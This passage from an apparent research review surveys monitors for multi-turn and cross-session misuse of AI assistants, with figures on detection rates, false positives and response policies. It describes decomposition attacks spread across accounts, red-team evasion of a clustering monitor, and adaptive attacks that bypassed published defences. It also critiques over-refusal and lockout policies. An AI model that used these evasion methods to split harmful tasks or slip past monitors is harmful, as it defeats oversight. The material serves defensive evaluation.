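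In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues developed lightweight sequential monitors, which judge requests together as they accumulate instead of one at a time. Liao, Wang and colleagues point out in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) that these monitors can work well while the whole history is visible in one conversation. An attacker who starts a new chat for each request removes that history, and each chat may then contain little sign of the attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) splits 253 harmful agent tasks into an average of six harmless-looking subtasks each, so an attacker with six accounts could submit just one subtask of a typical task from each account.

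### How much attackers gain by splitting a task

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much splitting questions helps an attacker and how hard it is to detect. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models usually refuse and a weak model can't answer. GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly when asked directly. A weak model got 51% right by splitting the questions into harmless-looking ones and combining GPT-5's replies.

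The split questions were also harder to detect. A guardrail trained on examples of each attack had an AUROC of 0.89 for ordinary jailbreaks and 0.76 for split questions. Brown and colleagues then stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a language model judge them together. This raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained guardrail.

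The paper lists false positive rates of 81% to 87% for the buffer when it caught 90% of the attacks. Each figure is exactly 1 minus the precision, so these rates are probably the share of alarms that were wrong. Either way, a company could hardly block users automatically on such alarms.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested the effect of separate sessions more directly by delivering the same subtasks in three ways. Over 1,080 runs on nine models, the average attack success rate was 18.7% in a single prompt, 26% over several turns and 37.4% over separate sessions. The models refused less often when they were given only one subtask. However, the test covered just two harmful goals, and splitting the task didn't meaningfully raise the success rate against two of the models.

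The detector Magnet keeps an inventory of the attack components each account has obtained. Experts first list the components of each attack. After every session, a language model checks which components the assistant's outputs contain. Magnet adds any new ones to the account's inventory and raises an alarm when the inventory covers a set share of the list. The inventory doesn't change when a user asks for the same component again or has harmless chats in between.

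Magnet detected 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each session separately, with only slightly lower precision. A simpler detector that kept the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions detected 72.0%. Most of Magnet's gain therefore came from looking across sessions rather than from its inventory of attack components. Magnet also can't detect an attack whose components aren't in the inventory.

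### A monitor that groups requests across accounts

A per-account inventory doesn't help when each account holds one component. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) instead group requests by content across accounts.

For each request, a standard monitor reads the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system also converts the conversation into an embedding *e* and finds the cluster of earlier conversations whose center *c* is most similar:

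*j*\* = the cluster *j* with the largest *e* · *c*(*j*)

If even that similarity is below a threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the nearest cluster and shifts that cluster's center slightly. Each cluster keeps a buffer of its suspicious conversations, without duplicates and sorted by score.

The system escalates a case when the current request looks suspicious but not enough to refuse outright, or when the cluster has built up evidence from other sessions. The second condition is met if the cluster holds enough conversations above a minimum score and its highest scores add up to more than a threshold. A language model then reads the request alongside the most suspicious conversations in the buffer and decides whether to refuse it. The model is instructed to treat similar steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one. For about 99%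 of requests, the whole process took little longer than the standard monitor alone.

#### Tests in simulated traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an automated attacker that divides hacking exercises among several agents, each of which sees only its own subtask. They hid 50 such attacks among harmless records of coding and web agents, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. They repeated the test five times with new harmless samples. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

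| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Linking improved detection at both traffic levels, by roughly 6 to 12 percentage points at similar false positive rates. The paper's opening experiment, in which a standard monitor caught only about a fifth of the divided attacks, might suggest a larger gain. The standard monitor probably did better in simulated traffic because an attack involves many requests and a single refusal counts as catching the attack, even though the other accounts can carry on.

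Brown and colleagues also report that their monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, their measure of delay fell from 37.2 harmful turns to 25.4. This measure appears from its notation to be a 99th percentile, and it counts a missed attack at its full length. Since the monitor missed 15% of attacks at that setting, the figure may depend more on the length of the missed attacks than on how soon the monitor typically raised an alarm.

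#### The red-team exercise

Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor attacked successive versions of it for two months, using 1,159 user IDs in 2,985 sessions. They found that changing names and vocabulary could scatter related requests across neighbouring clusters and delay the review. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in the buffers too long and caused false alarms. In response, the team changed the monitor to check several related clusters at once and to sort the stored evidence differently.

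The monitor flagged 82% of the 644 sessions in which testers tried to mislead the reviewing model with fake approvals, and all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation. It also flagged ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts accumulated, because the testers reused variants of the same attack under different IDs. More activity within a single conversation improved detection only up to a point. Brown and colleagues conclude that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete parts of a task.

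### Longer histories can hide an attack

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three ways to detect attacks spread over linked sessions: giving a language model everything the sessions contain, having it judge one session at a time, and giving it a memory limited to 50 entries, chosen for how unusual they are. The same model made the final judgment in all three. The test had 26 attacks, 14 ordinary harmless histories and 14 harmless histories that resemble attacks. In a second version, another model reworded the attacks to get past the single-session judge.

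| What the judge reads | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | Ordinary histories flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full history | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| 50 selected entries | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The single-session judge caught every original attack, but it also flagged most of the look-alikes, so it may have been too quick to flag. The judge given the full history missed six reworded attacks that the single-session judge caught, even though the history never filled more than 15% of the model's available context. Azarafrooz attributes this to harmless material outweighing the signal. Azarafrooz acknowledges that the samples are so small that most of these differences could be due to chance, but the results support keeping selected evidence instead of a full log.

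### The costs of linking sessions

Linking the wrong sessions can make harmless users look dangerous. Liao and colleagues trained a small model to find queries that serve the same hidden task, even if their wording and subject differ. In a collection of 50,000 real user queries, the model's top match belonged to the right task 96% of the time. This fell to 77% when they added similar queries from other tasks. In the hardest version, the five search models they compared found a correct top match for 88% to 96% of queries from harmless tasks, but only 51% to 62% of queries from harmful tasks.

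Liao and colleagues warn that unrelated queries can look like a harmful plan when combined. In the shop, a new employee might ask about staff prices an hour after two attackers did. A monitor that groups queries by content could then refuse the employee because of the attackers' queries, and the employee would have no way of knowing why.

The shop would also have to store and compare customers' conversations. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention, access and auditing among the problems to solve, and present their method as a way to select cases for review rather than a complete defence. It is possible to store less: once Magnet has read a session, it needs only a list of components for each account, whereas the clustering monitor keeps excerpts for its reviewing model to read. But a record that someone has collected most of the parts of an attack is also sensitive, especially if it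 is wrong.

Attackers can avoid account-based monitoring by opening new accounts, which resets any count of flags like the one tested on Gandalf. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) notes the same weakness in detecting fake product reviews, where disposable identities may leave too little evidence against any one account. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or internet address. Linking by address would have worked on the server scans GreyNoise recorded, most of which came from two addresses, but a careful attacker would use more.

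In the 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues argue that opening many accounts costs money and may itself look suspicious, and that companies could make it harder with stricter identity checks. Those checks would require every customer to give up some privacy. Asking for identification is easier to justify before helping someone hack a network than before answering a harmless question.

### A change point for an account or a cluster

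The definition also works for an account if we treat all its turns, in time order, as one long session. In the two-day example, the change point is again turn 5. With a long history, the monitor can also compare customers with their own past behaviour, a baseline that a nine-turn session lacks. A new account has no such history, and a shared account may appear to change whenever another family member uses it.

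A cluster of similar requests is harder, because it may not exist until the attack begins, leaving no earlier pattern to compare with. A monitor could instead track the rate of suspicious requests on a subject and look for when it rises. Another option is to define the cluster's closure turn as the first turn, in any account, at which the cluster's combined replies are enough to achieve the harmful goal. This assumes that the replies reach the same person, which the monitor usually can't verify.

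*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) counts an alarm on a harmful series of messages only if it falls within a "harm window", so a monitor gets no credit for flagging everyone at the start. But a window requires a known order of events, and there may be no meaningful order when agents work in parallel.

The order of the questions can determine whether CUSUM raises an alarm. Suppose a monitor links the three attackers' questions but also includes two harmless ones that score 0. Each harmless question lowers the total by 2, though never below zero. If the harmless questions fall between the attackers' questions, the total goes 1.6, 0, 2.6, 0.6, 3.8 and never reaches the alarm threshold of 4.6. If the harmless questions come first, the total reaches 7.4. When the sessions overlap and the logs don't record exact times, the result depends on how the monitor sorts the questions.

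An inventory like Magnet's avoids this problem because it ends up the same in any order. But without the order, an investigator can't tell which session turned from probing to exploitation, or whether an alarm came before closure. Azarafrooz's 50-entry memory has the same limitation because it lists messages by rank instead of time. The judge can identify the first suspicious message, but the scoring counts every part of an attack as detected once the judge flags the history, so the results don't show whether it found the right starting point.

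## What detection scores mean on real traffic

Most test sets for detectors contain a far higher proportion of attacks than an ordinary service would receive. Even if a detector's detection rate and false positive rate stay the same in live use, its alarms can therefore be mostly correct in the test but mostly false on real traffic.

### How many alarms are right

Kulkarni's best activation classifier detected 89.4% of the attacks in a mixed test set and flagged 2.4% of the harmless sessions. If *q* is the share of all sessions that are attacks, the share of alarms that are right is

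0.894 · *q* / (0.894 · *q* + 0.024 · (1 − *q*))

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 100,000 sessions and one in 1,000 is an attack. The classifier catches 89 of the 100 attacks but also flags about 2,400 harmless sessions, so only about 3.6% of the sessions it flags are attacks. If one session in ten is an attack, about 80% of the flagged sessions are attacks.

| Detector and test | Attacks detected | Harmless sessions flagged | Alarms that are right, 1 attack in 10 | Alarms that are right, 1 attack in 1,000 |
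|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni, mixed test | 89.4% | 2.4% | 80.5% | 3.6% |
| Kulkarni, real chats only | 55.3% | 5.4% | 53.2% | 1.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | 92.1% | 2.8% | 78.5% | 3.2% |

In the test by Hu and colleagues, 95.9% of the alarms were right, because 41.7% of the sessions were attacks.

If one session in 1,000 is an attack, Kulkarni's classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be right. The mixed test had only 834 harmless sessions, too few to confirm such a rate. Even if the classifier had flagged none of them, its true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.36%.

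### From turns to sessions

A detector with a low false positive rate per turn can still flag a large share of harmless sessions. If each turn of a harmless session has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 20-turn session has a chance of 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, of at least one false alarm. To flag only 1% of these sessions, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.05% per turn.

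False alarms probably cluster, like the flags in the Gandalf rule, so fewer than 18% of users would be affected. In the extreme case, where all of a user's turns trigger an alarm or none do, 1% of users would be affected.

In *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 2,400 conversations. They ran detectors on each conversation as a whole, then on each turn separately, flagging the conversation if any turn looked malicious. Their own detector, BAGEL, averages the scores of several small classifiers, each trained on a different collection of single prompts.

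| Detector | Harmless flagged, whole conversation | Harmless flagged, turn by turn | Attacks missed, whole conversation | Attacks missed, turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 6.2% | 23.9% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 10.0% | 19.6% | 83.5% | 77.5% |
| BAGEL, five classifiers | 74.8% | 89.4% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| BAGEL, nine classifiers | 50.8% | 59.7% | 15.5% | 18.0% |

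Reading turn by turn raised the false positive rate of every detector tested both ways. Detectors usually caught more attacks this way too, but BAGEL with nine classifiers caught fewer.

### Scores that count different things

F1 depends on the share of test sessions that are attacks, because that share affects how many of a detector's alarms are correct. The rates that Hassan and colleagues report imply that about 48% of their conversations were attacks. At that share, a detector that flagged every conversation would have an F1 of 0.65. BAGEL with five classifiers scored 0.66. ToxicDetector, which flagged only 6.7% of the harmless conversations and caught about half of the attacks, scored 0.65. A shop would probably much prefer ToxicDetector, but the F1 scores hardly differ. Hassan and colleagues point out the same problem in their single-prompt test, where flagging everything would have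 scored 0.89, higher than any of the detectors they compared.

Figures for how early a detector raises an alarm are just as hard to compare. SafeDream counts its lead back from the compliance point, and Kulkarni counts back from the first openly adversarial turn. TurnGate's training treats a block before closure as a mistake, so an early alarm can raise one detector's score and lower another's.

Datasets also differ in whether failed attempts count as attacks. Hu and colleagues labelled a training conversation as a jailbreak only if a reply contained harmful content, but used each source's own definition for testing.

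*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* shows how counting failed attempts can change a result. Its detector scored each user message separately and kept the highest score. For 149 successful Crescendo attacks, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. Adding 51 failed runs raised it to 0.59. Those runs had crashed and contained only the original harmful request as a single message, which was easier to recognise than a real multi-turn attack.

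Even two studies that count only successes can label the same conversation differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used methods for judging replies and notes that one method may accept a reply that another rejects.

### Why test scores are often too high

A detector can score well by learning how a dataset was made. If one pipeline wrote most of the attacks, the detector may recognise them by the phrases that pipeline repeats. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, the detector had an AUROC of 0.81 on attacks written by people and 0.50 on successful automated attacks. Both tests used the same harmless chats and scoring rule.

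The choice of harmless sessions affects the score just as much. In the same study, a detector given three user messages at a time had an AUROC of 0.98 against 183 synthetic chats and 0.76 against 2,000 real ones. The synthetic chats covered subjects such as cooking and travel, and most had only two turns. The real chats matched the attacks in length, so the drop reflects both more varied content and a fairer comparison of lengths. Some real chats contained jailbreak templates, but the researchers still counted them as harmless, so a few of the false alarms may have been correct detections.

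A threshold can fail on real traffic even when the detector ranks most attacks above harmless prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used single prompts to test four detectors that rely on a model's internal signals. They set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. At that setting, one detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the model.

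Setting the threshold on real prompts fixed most of this but exposed other weaknesses. With a target of 1% false positives, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across twelve attack families. MTK caught 17% on Llama-3 despite an AUROC of 0.96. A small change in the threshold can also greatly affect detection of a single attack family. On Llama-2, raising MTK's false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% raised its detection of one family from 11% to 100%.

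#### A large mixed benchmark

Hu and colleagues built a more varied test than most, with 14,038 conversations from many sources. They removed conversations that shared a beginning, an ending, or a first or last user message with a training conversation, to keep training data out of the test. They added harmless sessions that resemble attacks, and 278 very long harmless sessions so that a detector could not identify attacks by length alone. Their own detector encodes each message separately and then uses a second network to relate the messages.

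These precautions help, but they don't remove a generator's style. According to the benchmark's breakdown, Hu and colleagues generated about 55% of the attacks and 15% of the harmless sessions. Several harmless sources, including the real chats in WildChat, also appear in both training and testing. The long harmless sessions make up only 3% of the harmless set, so a single overall false positive rate doesn't show how the detector did on them.

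The detector gave late user messages up to 16 times as much weight in attacks as in harmless sessions. Hu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to detect escalation. It may have, but the ratio could also arise because fewer harmless sessions were long enough to have late messages. When they replaced the second network with a simple average of the messages, which ignores their order, detection fell from 92.1% to 75.6% and false positives rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. Relations between messages clearly helped, but the detector could still recognise most attacks without them. The test also covers only finished sessions, so it doesn't measure how soon the detector would raise an alarm.

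#### Attacks and datasets held out of training

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to assess the conversation before each reply. The model lists signs of manipulation, rates a harmless and a hostile explanation of the user's behaviour, and chooses whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or decline. The training attacks came from five attack methods and three pairs of attacker and target models, which makes it harder for the model to learn one pipeline's style. The training data also included 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects.

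Across seven attack methods, the average success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. For the five methods used in training, the average fell from 79.0% to 12.5%. For the two methods absent from training, success rates fell from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%. The training evidently generalised, though it protected somewhat less well against unfamiliar attacks.

A defence can also lower attack success by refusing more requests of every kind, harmless ones included. STAIR, the next-best defence in the comparison, reduced attack success to 31.4% but fully answered only 53.1% of harmless prompts that sounded sensitive, compared with 93.3% for TRACE. But those were single prompts, so the result doesn't show how often TRACE would wrongly refuse someone late in a long conversation about a sensitive subject.

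BAGEL's test differed most from its training data. Hassan and colleagues trained it only on single prompts, then tested it on multi-turn conversations from three other datasets, including the matched dialogues made for TurnGate. Its high false positive rates make it a poor choice for a live service as configured, but they probably predict its performance on unfamiliar conversations better than results on data from its training sources would have.

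### Attackers who know about the detector

Fixed test sets also leave out attackers who adapt to a defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and bypassed all of them, most with attack success rates above 90%. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

The gap was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). Averaged over several defences on one model, the best attack's success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. These studies cover jailbreaks and prompt injections in general, so their rates don't transfer directly to detectors of multi-turn attacks, which have had little testing against adaptive attackers. The automated attackers used against TRACE respond to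 the model's replies but were not built to defeat TRACE. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the list of warning signs could try to avoid them.

Checks that run outside the model can be harder to manipulate. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. When ordinary software checked each reply before delivery, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. The shop could use such a filter to block any reply containing its staff code. That would stop the receipt at turn 9, but not the reply at turn 8, which gives the user the last piece of the code without showing the whole code.

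Adding examples of a new attack can also make a detector worse at catching other attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues added examples resembling one missed attack family to MTK's reference data, detection of that family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change did not improve detection of that family and cut the average for the others from 47% to about 10%. A company that updates its detector after an incident therefore needs to retest it on older attacks.

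### Choosing a response

An alarm doesn't have to lead to a refusal. If a share *p* of alarms is right, acting on them is worthwhile when

*p* · (harm prevented) > (1 − *p*) · (cost of a mistake)

When only 3.6% of alarms are right, responding to them is worthwhile only if the benefit of preventing an attack is about 27 times the harm of responding to a false alarm. At 80%, a response can be worthwhile even if a false alarm does nearly four times as much harm as an attack. TurnGate builds a similar trade-off into its training by assigning separate penalties to different errors.

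Closer review does little harm to the user apart from some loss of privacy, but it takes staff time. In the shop with 100,000 sessions, the classifier would raise nearly 2,500 alarms. At five minutes each, staff would spend over 200 hours to find 89 attacks. An automated second check could reduce the work. If it kept 90% of the real attacks and cleared 95% of the false alarms, about 200 cases would remain, of which 80 would be attacks. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, which may not hold if the same unusual subjects trigger both.

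A more guarded reply is a reasonable response to weak evidence. At turn 6 of the discount-code session, the assistant could say that the shop changes its codes regularly but not explain how it creates them. A curious customer would lose almost nothing, and an attacker would have a harder time getting the code. A refusal inconveniences an honest user more and shows an attacker where the limit is. Suspending an account is even harder to justify on one alarm, because it cuts the customer off from everything they use the account for, while a determined attacker may open another.

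#### A response based on accumulated risk

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, combine these milder and stronger responses in one system. A language model rates the current message from 1 to 5. Two further checks look for hostile intent in the conversation so far and for earlier replies that may have helped an attacker. The risk score is

*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1) / 4) · *H*

where *R* is the rating of the current message and *H* is the weight of the warning signs from earlier turns. The history counts most when the current message looks harmless. THRD replies normally up to a score of 2, gives a guarded reply up to 3.5, and refuses above that. With an invented value of 2 for *H*, the responses would be:

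| Rating of the message | No earlier warning signs | Earlier warning signs (*H* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, normal reply | 3.0, guarded reply |
| 2 | 2.0, normal reply | 3.5, guarded reply |
| 3 | 3.0, guarded reply | 4.0, refusal |
| 4 | 4.0, refusal | 4.5, refusal |

THRD also adds a penalty when the score doesn't fall over three turns. Ma and colleagues intend the penalty to capture escalation, but it also applies when the score stays level.

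X-Teaming succeeded on 86.7% of harmful requests against an unprotected Llama-3 model and on 1.6% against the same model with THRD. THRD's checks took about 22 seconds per turn on that model, which would be a long wait for a shop's customer.

After one refusal, THRD refuses every later turn in the session. Removing this lock raised attack success from 1.6% to 5.2%, so the lock stops some attackers who try again. Its effect on harmless users is unknown because Ma and colleagues measured wrongful refusals only on single prompts, which have no later turns for the lock to refuse. On Llama-3, the wrongful refusal rate was 18.8% with THRD and 16.0% for the unprotected model.

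The lock makes each wrongful refusal more disruptive. Suppose a harmless user has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly refused at each of 20 turns. Without the lock, the user loses 0.2 turns on average. With it, the average rises to about two turns, all lost by the 18% of users who get locked out. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the lock may be too cautious for general use and suggest a way for conversations to recover. Allowing recovery would probably be better for a shop protecting a discount code, while the lock is easier to justify for a service that could reveal how to make a weapon.
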